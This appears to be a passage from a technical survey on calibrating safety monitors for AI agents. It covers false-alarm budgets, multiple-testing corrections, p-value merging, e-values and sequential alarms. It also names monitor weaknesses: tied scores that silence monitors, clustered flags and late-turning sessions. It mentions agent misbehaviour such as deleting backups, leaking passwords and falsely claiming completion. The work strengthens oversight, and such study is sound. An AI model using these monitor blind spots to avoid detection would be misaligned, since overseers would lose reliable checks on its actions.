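Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, built monitors that warn when an AI agent is heading for failure, so a false alarm is a warning on a run that succeeds. To compare with their main monitor, a neural network, they trained 48 finite automata, which are simpler monitors that are always in one of a limited number of states, each with a single risk score. They trained one for each combination of four benchmarks, four limits on the number of states (8 to 64) and three random starting points. They set each alarm threshold from successful calibration runs, with a false alarm budget of 10%. On the test runs, 25 of the 48 automata never raised an alarm, including all 12 on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks.

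The cause was tied scores. Huang and colleagues give the arithmetic for a related group of automata on WebArena. A 10% budget allowed at most 12 of the 136 successful calibration runs to score above the threshold. But between 15 and 62 of the runs had reached the automaton's riskiest state and shared the same top score, so any threshold low enough to flag one of them would have flagged them all. The only threshold within budget was above every score the automaton could produce. The neural network had almost no ties on the same runs, so its threshold could fall just above the thirteenth-highest score.

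A monitor that never raises an alarm passes any test of its false alarm rate. The WebArena automata also ranked risky moments above safe ones well, achieving 90% to 97% of the neural network's performance on that measure. Only a test on failed runs would have exposed the problem. A rounding error partly hid it at first. The software compared scores with too few digits, so in several runs it treated tied scores as above the threshold and raised alarms.

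Monitors built on language models are prone to the same failure. *ConformalGuard* found that Claude produced only 11 distinct scores and GPT-4o only 10. If a monitor gives its top score to 1% of good sessions, no threshold can meet a limit of 0.05% without silencing the monitor. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a monitor with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which kept only about a tenth of its power at a false alarm rate of 1%. Finer scores help, and Apollo Research notes that averaging several models' ratings produces fractions, which allow more precise thresholds. On another benchmark, Huang and colleagues let their automata have more states, and the number of silent ones fell from 13 to 1.

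The neural network exceeded its 10% false alarm budget on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. Its average false alarm rate was between 10.8% and 13.1% in all six versions of the test. The six versions shared one calibration set of 718 successful runs, so one unlucky sample would have affected them all. With calibration and test sets of that size, chance alone typically shifts the measured rate by about 1.6 percentage points.

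### Ten tests calibrated on two runs

In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) monitored a small language model during further training to detect damage. The system ran ten tests, checking five statistics of the model's internal activity for both a rise and a fall. It raised an alarm as soon as any test crossed its threshold. Wang used the union bound to keep the chance of a false alarm in a healthy run to at most 5%, allowing each test a 0.5% chance.

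Wang trained three healthy runs from different random starting points, set the thresholds on two of them and tested on the third, repeating this so that each run was held out once. The system detected every kind of damage within 60 training steps. But it raised a false alarm on the held-out healthy run all three times, after 60, 460 and 450 steps, even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations wide.

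The union bound was correct, but two runs were too few to show that each test met its 0.5% limit. With two runs, the measured false alarm rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. By the binomial formula, certifying 0.5% for one test would take 598 healthy runs. Each run supplied about 60 measurements, but they all shared that run's starting point and varied less within a run than between healthy runs. Wang then measured each run relative to its own start, which removed one of the three false alarms.

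Wang also tested 12 independent channels on artificial data, with calibration and test data drawn from the same distribution. Wang set thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration series. On new data, the channels' false alarm rates ranged from 4% to 58%, and the chance that at least one of the 12 raised a false alarm was 98.5%. This is close to the 99% expected from the ranking argument behind conformal p-values. A new series has a one in three chance of scoring higher than both calibration series, so the chance of at least one false alarm across 12 independent channels is 1 − (2/3)^12, or about 99%. With 1,999 calibration series, this chance would be about 0.6%.

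## Sharing one false-alarm budget among monitors

Once the operator knows each monitor's false alarm rate, they need to divide the false-alarm budget of 1% per session among all 20 monitors. Suppose every monitor reads each session once, when the session ends, and reports a single p-value for it. The deletion monitor's null hypothesis is that the session contains no destructive deletion. If the agent leaks a password but deletes nothing important, an alarm from the password monitor is true and one from the deletion monitor is false.

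### Equal and unequal shares

The Bonferroni correction gives each of *m* monitors an equal share of the total budget α, so a monitor raises an alarm when its p-value is α/m or less. With 1% and 20 monitors, that level is 0.05%. To prove that the total stays within budget, let m₀ be the number of monitors whose null hypothesis is true in the session. Only these can raise a false alarm, and each does so with probability at most α/m. By the union bound,

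P(at least one false alarm) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

This proof holds for any dependence, although *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) lists Bonferroni among the corrections that assume independence. Splitting the budget across the 50 steps as well gives the 0.001% per check mentioned earlier.

The shares can also be unequal. In weighted Bonferroni, monitor *i* gets the level wᵢα, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The same proof works because the levels still add up to α. The operator has to fix the weights before seeing any p-values. Otherwise the operator could always give the whole 1% to the monitor with the smallest p-value, and 20 independent monitors would flag 18% of good sessions.

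If a lost backup is the worst thing that can happen, the operator might give the deletion monitor half the budget, or 0.5%. That leaves 0.026% for each of the other 19 monitors, and a conformal p-value can get that low only with at least 3,799 calibration sessions.

### Šidák and Holm

If the monitors err independently, the Šidák correction uses exactly the whole budget. It sets each level to 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), so that all *m* monitors raise no alarm on a good session with probability 1 − α. For 20 monitors, the level is 0.0502% instead of 0.05%. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar gap, about 0.5% of the level, for 50 to 400 tests.

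Šidák's correction also holds if the monitors are more likely to stay silent together than independent monitors would be. If they tend to raise false alarms on different sessions, the total false-alarm rate slightly exceeds the budget, reaching 1.005% if no two false alarms ever coincide.

Holm's method can raise more alarms than Bonferroni with the same guarantee:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
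2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger, stop without raising an alarm.
3. Otherwise raise that monitor's alarm and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after with α/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its level.

Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0004 from the deletion monitor, 0.00052 from the monitor for false completion, and 0.003 from another monitor. Bonferroni raises only the deletion alarm, because 0.00052 is above its threshold of 0.0005. Holm compares the second p-value with 1% / 19, or about 0.000526, and raises that alarm too. It stops at 0.003, which is above 1% / 18.

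The guarantee still holds under Holm's method. Every alarm before the first false one in the sorted order is true, and there can be at most m − m₀ of those, so the first false alarm was tested at a level of at most α/m₀. Holm's method can therefore raise a false alarm only if at least one of the m₀ monitors with a true null hypothesis has a p-value of α/m₀ or less. By the union bound, that happens with probability at most α.

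Holm and Bonferroni flag the same sessions for review, because both start by comparing the smallest p-value with α/m. Within a flagged session, Holm can raise alarms for more monitors, which is useful when each monitor triggers its own action, such as masking a password or restoring a file.

### What the division costs in power

Suppose a monitor's scores on good sessions follow a normal distribution, and bad behaviour shifts them upwards by three standard deviations. If the threshold is *z* standard deviations above the average score on good sessions, the power is Φ(3 − z), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most *x*.

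| Tests sharing the 1% | Level for each | Threshold *z* | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.88 | 55% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 3.29 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 4.26 | 10% |

Sharing the budget among 20 monitors raises the miss rate for each kind of bad behaviour from 25% to 61%. To restore 75% power, the behaviour would have to shift a monitor's average score by almost four standard deviations. The last row applies to bad behaviour that shows up in a single step.

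A shift of three standard deviations is realistic for a good monitor. The language-model monitor in *StepShield* had 95.4% power at a 5.6% false alarm rate, which would correspond to a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations if its scores were normally distributed. Under the same assumption, its power at a 0.05% false alarm rate would be about 49%.

The loss is still worth accepting if each monitor detects a kind of bad behaviour that the others can't detect. If the 20 kinds are equally common, a single monitor with the whole 1% false-alarm budget catches 75% of one kind, which is less than 4% of all bad sessions, while twenty monitors sharing that budget catch 39% of all bad sessions.

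Unequal weights increase the number of bad sessions caught only when bad behaviour is concentrated in the types that the favoured monitors detect. Giving the deletion monitor half the budget raises its power from 39% to 66% but lowers the power of each of the others to 32%. The operator then catches more bad sessions overall if at least about one in five of them involves a destructive deletion. If fewer do, the extra weight makes sense only if deletions do more harm than the other bad behaviour.

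### Monitors that err together

Bonferroni leaves much of the false-alarm budget unused when monitors duplicate each other. If all 20 were copies of one monitor, they would raise their false alarms on the same sessions, and the combined false-alarm rate would be 0.05% instead of the permitted 1%. Each copy could have used the full 1%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that people who evaluate AI systems commonly apply Bonferroni to comparisons that are strongly dependent because they share test items.

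How much an operator could recover depends on how strongly the monitors' scores are correlated. The next table shows the level at which 20 monitors would together flag exactly 1% of good sessions, assuming normally distributed scores with the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between scores | Level for each monitor | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 42% |
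| 0.9 | 0.23% | 57% |
| 1 | 1% | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 hardly helps, because normally distributed scores with that correlation rarely reach extreme values together. Real monitors may do so more often, for example when two of them use the same language model and misclassify the same unusual command.

The operator can find the right level without modelling the dependence, by calibrating the smallest p-value across all the monitors:

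1. Collect acceptable sessions and split them at random into two sets.
2. Use the first set to turn each monitor's scores into conformal p-values.
3. For every session in the second set, record the smallest of its 20 p-values.
4. With *n* sessions in the second set, let *k* be (n + 1) × 1%, rounded down, and take the *k*-th lowest recorded value as the threshold.
5. Flag a new session if any monitor's p-value is below the threshold.

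The smallest p-value is itself a score, so the ranking argument for conformal p-values limits the chance of flagging a good session to at most k / (n + 1), no matter how the monitors depend on each other.

The first set has to be large enough to separate very small p-values. With 1,999 sessions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05%, and about 1% of good sessions would reach it on at least one of 20 independent monitors. The threshold could then equal that lowest value, and no session could fall below it. With 9,999 sessions, only about 0.2% of good sessions would reach the lowest p-value. A second set of 1,999 sessions gives k = 20, which typically puts the real total false-alarm rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%. Together the two sets take a little more than a day of traffic.

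Timans and colleagues do something similar with a single set of sessions, adapting a resampling method that Westfall and Young published in 1993. They rank each monitor's scores, keep the highest rank in each session and set the threshold from those ranks. Using the same sessions for both steps saves data but can break the guarantee in small samples. With 99 sessions, 20 independent monitors and a 5% budget, each monitor's threshold is almost always its highest calibration score, and a new good session has an 18% chance of exceeding at least one threshold.

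In their simulations, the method needed roughly 100 sessions per test for a 5% budget when the tests were uncorrelated. That leaves about five calibration sessions above each monitor's threshold. Keeping five above the threshold at a 1% budget would take about 500 sessions per monitor, or 10,000 for all 20.

In one of their tests on real data, the task was to predict 16 related product prices at once, with at most a 10% chance that any interval would miss the true value. Without a correction, the chance was 50%. Bonferroni reduced it to 4%, well below the limit. Joint calibration used the full 10%, and its intervals were 29% narrower on average than Bonferroni's.

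However, the threshold depends on how much the monitors' false alarms overlap. If they come to overlap less, the total false-alarm rate may rise above 1%, whereas a Bonferroni correction would still keep it within 1%.

### Merging 20 p-values into one

Instead of comparing each p-value with a threshold, the operator can merge all 20 into one p-value for the hypothesis that everything in the session is acceptable. Besides Bonferroni, which multiplies the smallest p-value by *m*, the main rules are:

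- Fisher's method computes −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the p-values and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom.
- Simes's method sorts the p-values, multiplies the *i*-th smallest by m/i and takes the lowest result.
- The averaging rule doubles the ordinary average.
- The harmonic mean is *m* divided by the sum of the reciprocals 1/p.
- The Cauchy method averages tan((0.5 − p)π) over the monitors and converts the average T back into a p-value, 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

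*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) derives the factors by which several of these combinations must be multiplied to remain valid under any dependence among the tests. Twice the ordinary average of p-values is a valid p-value, and no smaller factor works in general. The geometric mean must be multiplied by *e*, about 2.72. The factor for the harmonic mean grows with the number of tests and is about 5.5 for 20 tests. For Simes, an older result by Hommel gives a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6, for 20 tests.

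The table applies the rules to two sessions. In the first, one monitor reports 0.0002 and the other 19 report 0.5. In the second, all 20 report 0.004.

| Rule | Dependence it tolerates | One strong signal | Twenty equal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Any | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| Fisher | None | 0.33 | Below 10⁻²⁵ |
| *e* × geometric mean | Any | 0.92 | 0.011 |
| Simes | Many kinds of positive dependence | 0.004 | 0.004 |
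| Simes × 3.6 | Any | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Twice the average | Any | 0.95 | 0.008 |
| Harmonic mean | Pairwise normal, at very low levels | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Harmonic mean × 5.5 | Any | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Cauchy | Pairwise normal, at very low levels | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Fisher's result for the second session would be overwhelming evidence if the 20 monitors were independent, but if they are copies of one monitor, it counts the same p-value of 0.004 twenty times. With copies, Fisher's method would flag 20% of good sessions when set to flag 1%. Some versions of the method adjust for dependence, but Vovk and Wang point out that these versions give only approximate p-values.

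Doubling the average p-value has the opposite weakness. With a 1% false-alarm budget, this rule raises an alarm only if the 20 p-values add up to 0.1 or less, so a single p-value above 0.1 prevents an alarm, however low the others are. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) notes that the rule often has less power than Bonferroni unless the p-values are very highly correlated. A password leak will usually set off only one or two of the 20 monitors, so the rule would miss nearly all such leaks.

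The harmonic mean and the Cauchy method do well on both sessions. Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, offers the harmonic mean as a more powerful alternative to Bonferroni, which Wilson thinks penalises large numbers of tests too heavily. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, developed a test for large genetic studies that is quick to compute even when the p-values are correlated. They say it is valid under arbitrary dependency structures, but their theorem assumes that every pair of underlying test statistics is jointly normal. Even then, the false alarm rate matches the intended rate only in the limit as the intended rate goes to zero.

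*Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025) explains that the existing proofs assume p-values become nearly independent as they approach zero. Two monitors that share a language model may well violate this assumption. Even in the worst case, though, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the plain harmonic mean can flag at most about 5.5% of good sessions, and the Simes test at most 3.6%.

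The number of tests also affects the false alarm rate. *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test* (Ota, 2026) analyses normal scores that share one common influence, so that every pair has the same correlation ρ. As the number of tests K grows and ρ shrinks, the false alarm rate approaches the intended level only if ρ × (ln K)³ goes to zero. For 1,000 checks with a correlation of 0.05, Ota's approximation gives a false alarm rate of about 6% at a nominal 5%, but very close to 1% at a nominal 1%. With only 20 monitors and a 1% budget, shared failures are a bigger concern than the number of tests.

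The Cauchy method also has a problem with conformal p-values. If a monitor gives most sessions its lowest possible score, those sessions get a p-value of exactly 1, which the tangent function turns into minus infinity. One such p-value cancels any evidence from the other 19 monitors. *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (2026) mentions a variant that cuts off the negative half of the Cauchy distribution.

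In the *MATCH* (2026) simulations, the Cauchy method had the most power, followed by a Bonferroni-type minimum and then the harmonic mean. The comparison favours the Cauchy method because the simulations applied a correction factor to the harmonic mean but not to the Cauchy method.

For the invented deployment, Bonferroni or the jointly calibrated minimum is the better choice, because both react to a single strong signal and let the reviewer see which monitor raised it. The other rules are better suited to several monitors that look for the same thing. A later section covers e-values, which the operator can average under any dependence without a penalty factor.

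### A search through a document

Meta's TextSeal is a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in the text that a language model writes. Like a bank of monitors, its detector has to run many tests, because someone may paste a few AI-written paragraphs anywhere in a long human-written report. Each additional passage it tests raises the chance of wrongly accusing someone who didn't use AI.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) first limits the number of tests. An 8,000-token document contains about 32 million possible passages, but TextSeal tests only 486 windows. Window lengths double from 64 tokens to 4,096, and windows of the same length start half a length apart. At least one window covers half or more of any watermarked passage above the minimum length.

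The detector then takes the best result from three strategies: a test of the whole text, the best single window, and the best combination of up to five windows. It multiplies each p-value by the number of alternatives within its strategy, and then by three. This amounts to weighted Bonferroni, with a third of the budget for each strategy. With a total budget of 1%, the whole text is tested at a level of 0.33%, a single window at about one in 146,000, and a particular set of three windows at about one in 29 billion. If the search covered all 32 million passages, each would be tested at only about one in 10 billion.

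Sander and colleagues hid 400 watermarked tokens in Wikipedia text. The whole-text test stopped detecting them at the 1% level once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens, while the search still gave a p-value below 0.0001 at 12,000. When they split the 400 tokens into pieces within an 8,000-token document, the search succeeded with up to three pieces but lost power with five, because the signal in each piece of about 80 tokens was too weak to remain significant after the correction. If most of a text carries the watermark, searching raises the p-value by at most a factor of three.

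The union bound is sound here, but the p-values have to be accurate at very low levels. On a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages, false alarm rates closely followed the intended levels down to about one in 10,000. That check covered whole passages of 256 tokens, and the search needs accurate p-values at levels at least 15 times lower.

TextSeal's results also suggest combining the scores of near-duplicate monitors before computing a p-value. TextSeal alternates between two secret keys as it generates text, so the detector has two scores for every token. In experiments, adding up the scores and computing one p-value worked better than computing a p-value for each key and merging them with Fisher's method. An operator with four similar deletion monitors could likewise average their scores, calibrate the average as one monitor, and divide the budget among 17 monitors instead of 20.

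After an alarm, TextSeal drops the search correction and marks individual sentences as watermarked. The 1% limit therefore applies only to the claim that the document contains a watermark somewhere, and any particular marked sentence may be human-written. Similarly, when an operator highlights the most suspicious steps in a flagged session, the limit applies only to the flag on the whole session, and any particular highlighted step may be harmless.

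## Checking the same session at every step

To stop an agent before it wipes a backup, a monitor has to check every step as it happens, and all 50 checks have to share the monitor's budget of 0.05% per session.

### How repeated looks break a threshold

Suppose the deletion monitor flags 2% of steps as suspicious in good sessions and 20% in sessions where the agent is deleting things it shouldn't, and that it flags each step independently of the others. One flag can't be enough to raise an alarm, because 64% of good 50-step sessions would contain at least one.

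An operator who waits until the session ends can count the flags. A good session collects six or more flags with probability 0.048%, so an alarm at six flags stays within the budget, and it catches 95% of bad sessions.

Running the same kind of test after every step increases the chance of a false alarm. In a good session, the first two steps both draw flags with probability 0.04%. The first eight steps draw three or more with probability 0.04%, and the first 19 draw four or more with probability 0.05%. Each of these results would justify an alarm if the operator tested only once. But across 50 tests, at least one raises a false alarm in 0.18% of good sessions, more than three times the budget. Twenty such monitors would together raise false alarms in about 3.5% of good sessions, or 350 a day.

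Statisticians call repeated checks of the same session "peeking". GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a software library for tracking AI systems in use, applies the formula for independent checks to these repeated looks. That formula is correct when every look uses fresh data. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per look, Gao calculates a 40% chance of at least one false alarm after 10 looks and 64% after 20.

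The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly when each look reuses all the earlier data, because successive results then resemble each other. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-Values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated medical trials with 20 looks, each at a 2.5% level. With no real treatment effect, 14.8% of the trials produced a positive result, compared with 40% under the formula for independent looks. But a test that keeps the same significance level while data accumulate without end will eventually raise a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of monitoring for AI evaluation systems, reran an ordinary 5% test on a moving window after every observation. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged data streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

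### Planning the looks in advance

An operator who knows the maximum number of steps can divide the budget among them. With 50 steps, each check gets 0.001%, and a conformal p-value that small needs at least 99,999 calibration sessions. In the flag example, the monitor could then never raise an alarm, because a flag on a single step has a 2% probability in a good session, which is well above 0.001%.

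Medical statisticians waste less of the error budget by setting all the thresholds together, using the known correlation between looks. A common plan makes the early thresholds very strict and the last one almost as lenient as for a single look. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation, one such plan kept false positives at 2.5% over 20 looks and detected a real effect in 86% of trials. However, the calculation needs a statistic whose behaviour is known, such as an average over many patients, and no comparable theory describes raw scores from a language model.

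### Calibrating on the worst score of a session

A monitor with one fixed threshold raises an alarm somewhere in a session exactly when the session's highest score crosses that threshold. The operator can therefore treat the highest score as the session's only score:

1. Run the monitor on *n* acceptable sessions and record the highest score in each.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
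4. In a new session, raise an alarm as soon as any step scores above it.

The ranking argument for conformal p-values shows that the chance of a false alarm in a session is at most α, however strongly the steps depend on one another. A budget of 0.05% requires 1,999 calibration sessions instead of 99,999. The monitor can act immediately because a session's highest score so far never falls. For the same reason, an operator can use each monitor's highest score to compute the jointly calibrated minimum p-value and cover all 1,000 checks with a single 1% budget.

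*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with dividing the budget among steps. It tested monitors on an image generator that turns noise into a picture in 18 steps. The monitors were meant to detect, before the picture was finished, that the generator was reproducing a training image. The study had 383 calibration runs. With a 5% budget, dividing by 18 required at least 359, and calibrating on the worst score required 19.

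Dividing the budget gave false alarm rates of about 2% for both kinds of score tested, because errors at neighbouring steps overlapped. Worst-score calibration used nearly all of the budget, with rates of 4.4% and 5.0%. Power was above 99% with either method, so the main benefit of the extra false alarms was earlier detection. For one kind of score, the average alarm came when the picture still had a noise level of 7.7 instead of 4.9, but for the other, alarms came hardly any earlier.

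The guarantee depends on new sessions being about as long as the calibration sessions. If the steps err independently and sessions grow from 50 to 150 steps, each monitor's false alarm rate rises from 0.05% to 0.15%, and the combined rate for 20 monitors rises from 1% to about 3%. Even if session lengths don't change, the 0.05% is an average over all lengths, and long sessions have a higher rate than short ones.

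Calibrating strictly on the worst score can also leave a monitor with no power to detect unsafe attempts. In one of Gao's experiments, a monitor of an agent's internal activity ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time. Each test case contained ten attempts at the same task, and Gao set the threshold using the highest score among each case's safe attempts. At a 5% budget, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

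### Betting against a good session

Anytime-valid tests keep their guarantee without a planned number of looks. Imagine a gambler who starts a session with $1 and bets that it is bad. At each step the gambler stakes everything on a ticket that multiplies the stake by 10 if the monitor flags the step and by 0.816 if it doesn't. In a good session the ticket is fair:

0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 = 1

In a bad session the average multiplier is about 2.65, so the gambler's money tends to grow.

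The payoff from a $1 ticket is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The gambler's money after *t* steps, M_t, is an e-process, because it is an e-value no matter when the gambler chooses to stop. The decision to stop may depend on anything that has happened so far but not on future steps.

The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/α, which is 2,000 for a budget of 0.05%. Three flags are never enough, but four in the first 11 steps are, since 10⁴ × 0.816⁷ is about 2,416. If the fourth flag comes at step 12, the money reaches only 1,972 and the monitor needs a fifth.

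Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits the chance of a false alarm:

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any step *t*) ≤ α

The proof is short. Let the gambler stop as soon as the money reaches 1/α, or at step *T* if that never happens. Under the null hypothesis, the expected amount at the stop is at most 1. Whenever the gambler has reached the threshold, the amount is at least 1/α, so

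(1/α) × P(threshold reached by step *T*) ≤ 1

Multiplying both sides by α gives the result for *T* steps. Since the bound is the same for every *T*, it also holds for a session of any length. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as an extension of Markov's inequality, which bounds the same probability at one fixed time.

Each multiplier is the probability of a result in a bad session divided by its probability in a good one, so 20% / 2% gives 10 and 80% / 98% gives 0.816. The running product of these multipliers is the likelihood ratio that Abraham Wald used in the 1940s for the sequential probability ratio test. For a miss rate β, the test raises an alarm when the ratio reaches roughly (1 − β)/α and accepts the null hypothesis when it falls to roughly β/(1 − α). With β at 10%, the deletion monitor would clear a session after 12 steps without a flag. A safety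 monitor should not clear sessions at the lower threshold, because an agent that has behaved well for 12 steps can still delete a backup at step 31.

Among all e-processes, the likelihood ratio has the highest expected logarithm in a bad session. In the example, its logarithm grows by 0.298 per step on average, so the ratio reaches 2,000 after about ln(2,000) / 0.298, or 25 steps.

### What an open-ended guarantee costs

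The next table compares three alarm rules in the flag example. The last one counts flags and raises an alarm at the sixth.

| Alarm when | False alarms in 50 steps | Bad sessions caught by step 11 | By step 24 | By step 50 | False alarms in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence reaches 2,000 | 0.02% | 16% | 55% | 89% | At most 0.05% |
| Evidence reaches 1,001 | 0.04% | 16% | 57% | 92% | At most 0.1% |
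| Sixth flag appears | 0.05% | 1% | 34% | 95% | 93% |

Counting to six catches the most bad sessions when every session stops at 50 steps, though it catches them later. It is useless if sessions can run to 500 steps, while the betting rule at 2,000 keeps the same guarantee.

The betting rule uses less than half its budget in a 50-step session, partly because it reserves some for steps after the 50th. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains how to gain power by lowering the threshold below 1/α when the number of steps is limited. In the example, a threshold of 1,001 would raise power from 89% to 92% while staying within the 0.05% budget.

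Overshoot is another source of waste. After three flags in a row the gambler has $1,000, and a fourth flag turns that into $10,000, although $2,000 would have been enough. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) gives a general way to use this excess while keeping the same error limit.

In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trial, a betting test detected the effect in 72% of cases, 14 percentage points fewer than the plan with 20 fixed looks. They also report that the ranking reverses if researchers look after every pair of patients, with 75% power for the betting test and 10% for the plan. This reversal is probably a numerical artifact. The plan's false positive rate in that run was 4.3%, even though they had recalibrated it to 2.5%. If the first two treated patients both respond and the first two untreated patients don't, the estimated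 variance is zero and the test statistic is infinite, so no threshold can prevent a positive result. The probability of this is 4.4% when there is no effect and 9.9% when there is one, which nearly match the reported 4.3% and 10%. Under the usual normal approximation, the same type of plan would keep about 86% power with continuous looks, so the real advantage of the betting test is that it doesn't need a plan.

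### Fair odds at every step

The guarantee requires that at each step of a good session, the monitor has at most a 2% chance of flagging, *given everything that has happened so far*. The steps need not be independent. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* that the product of the multipliers is an e-process as long as each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1 given the past.

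An overall flag rate of 2% is not enough to keep false alarms within the budget. Suppose flags cluster, so that the step after a flag has a 50% chance of another, while the overall rate stays at 2%. Right after a flag, the gambler's average multiplier is then 5.4 instead of 1. More than 2% of good sessions would raise a false alarm, over 40 times the budget. Clusters like this are likely when a monitor reads the whole conversation at every step, because one odd command stays in the input for the rest of the session.

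A small error in the rate also matters. If the monitor actually flags 3% of steps in good sessions, independently, the false alarm rate over 50 steps is roughly three times the budget. The error can compound further in longer sessions.

By contrast, a wrong guess about bad sessions reduces only the power. Sokolova and Sokolov varied the fraction of the gambler's money staked on each pair of patients. The best fraction, 0.31, gave 72% power, while 0.10 gave 12% and 0.50 gave 59%. False positives stayed at or below 1.4% for every fraction. In the deletion example, if bad sessions draw flags on 5% of steps instead of 20%, the gambler loses money in a typical bad session, and the monitor will miss most bad sessions.

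A session that turns bad late is another problem. After 40 steps without a flag, the gambler has $0.0003 left and needs seven flags in a row to reach $2,000. The operator can limit this loss by dividing the initial dollar among 50 gamblers, one of whom starts betting at each step. Their total is still an e-process, and the gambler who starts at step 41 can trigger the alarm with five flags in a row. But the alarm still needs flags at several steps, so it is poorly suited to catching harm that takes only one step.

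### E-valuator

Real monitors produce scores rather than flags with known probabilities. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates the likelihood ratio from labelled data. Its null hypothesis is that an agent's run will succeed, so a false alarm is an alarm on a successful run. At each step a separate model, the verifier, scores the run so far.

Their method splits the labelled runs into two parts. On the first part, it trains a simple classifier (logistic regression) for each step to estimate *f*, the probability of success given all the scores up to that step. With π as the overall share of successful runs, the estimated evidence is

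M_t = (1 − f)/f × π/(1 − π)

This is the odds of failure given the scores, divided by the odds of failure before seeing any. By Bayes' rule, it equals the likelihood ratio if *f* and π are exact.

Sadhuka and colleagues offer two thresholds for this evidence, one of which is 1/α, as in Ville's inequality. That threshold's guarantee holds for the true likelihood ratio, but each step has its own classifier, and nothing ensures that the classifiers' estimates behave like fair bets.

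The other is a quantile threshold, which uses the second part of the data. The method records the highest M_t in each successful run and sets the threshold high enough that, with say 95% confidence, at most a share α of future successful runs will cross it. This is worst-score calibration applied to estimated evidence, so errors in the classifiers cannot invalidate the guarantee. For a 0.05% budget, it would need 5,990 good sessions, the same number as a certificate for one monitor.

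They tested both versions on two sets of mathematics problems, three sets of other questions and a collection of online chess games, using 20% of each for calibration. On HotpotQA, where an agent has to combine facts from several documents, the results at a 50% target were:

| Method | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier score, adjusted to match observed success rates | 61% | 84% |
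| E-valuator with the quantile threshold | 48% | 81% |
| E-valuator with the 1/α threshold | 21% | 62% |

The 1/α threshold leaves more of the budget unused when runs are short. Runs on MedQA, a set of medical questions, averaged 2.4 steps, compared with 4.7 on HotpotQA. The threshold's false alarm rate on MedQA was only 4.5% at the same 50% target.

Sadhuka and colleagues also tested the same evidence with a Bonferroni correction, testing each step at level α/T, where T is the length of the longest calibration run. This kept false alarms within the target but was even more conservative than the 1/α threshold. For an e-value, a level of α/T normally means a threshold of T/α. If they used that threshold, the Bonferroni version could never raise more alarms than the 1/α version, so the comparison is weak evidence about how Bonferroni performs with calibrated p-values.

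Stopping runs at the alarm also saved computation. On the MATH dataset, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy with 81% of the tokens, while stopping on the verifier's score alone needed more than 95% of the tokens for the same accuracy.

The chess games are the closest match to a 50-step session, since many last 50 moves or more. In these games, the false alarm rate with the 1/α threshold exceeded its target at low values of α, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated ratios for long games. In their 2025 abstract, they promised monitoring over arbitrarily long sequences of actions, but that phrase is missing from the *E-valuator* abstract on the ICML 2026 site.

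A safety team would also struggle to find enough bad sessions to train the classifiers. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled runs were enough, but failures are common in their datasets. If one session in 10,000 is bad, the invented deployment has about one bad session a day, or 18 a year for each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, so the operator would have to stage bad sessions. If the staged sessions are unrealistic, power will fall, but the quantile threshold will still limit false alarms because it depends only on good sessions.

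### One calibrated threshold

Schirmer and colleagues tested whether a monitor needs estimated evidence. Their alternative compares every raw score with one threshold that stays fixed throughout the session. They offer two ways to set it.

Let R(c) be the share of the *n* good calibration sessions in which any step crosses threshold *c*, and let ε be the permitted false alarm rate. (Their scores run the other way, with low values meaning danger, but the method is the same.) Conformal risk control picks the lowest *c* for which

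n/(n + 1) × R(c) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

If *A* calibration sessions raise an alarm, the condition becomes (*A* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε. This is the same rule as for a conformal p-value on the session's highest score, so it also limits the false alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets.

The stricter method picks the lowest *c* for which

U(c, n, δ) ≤ ε

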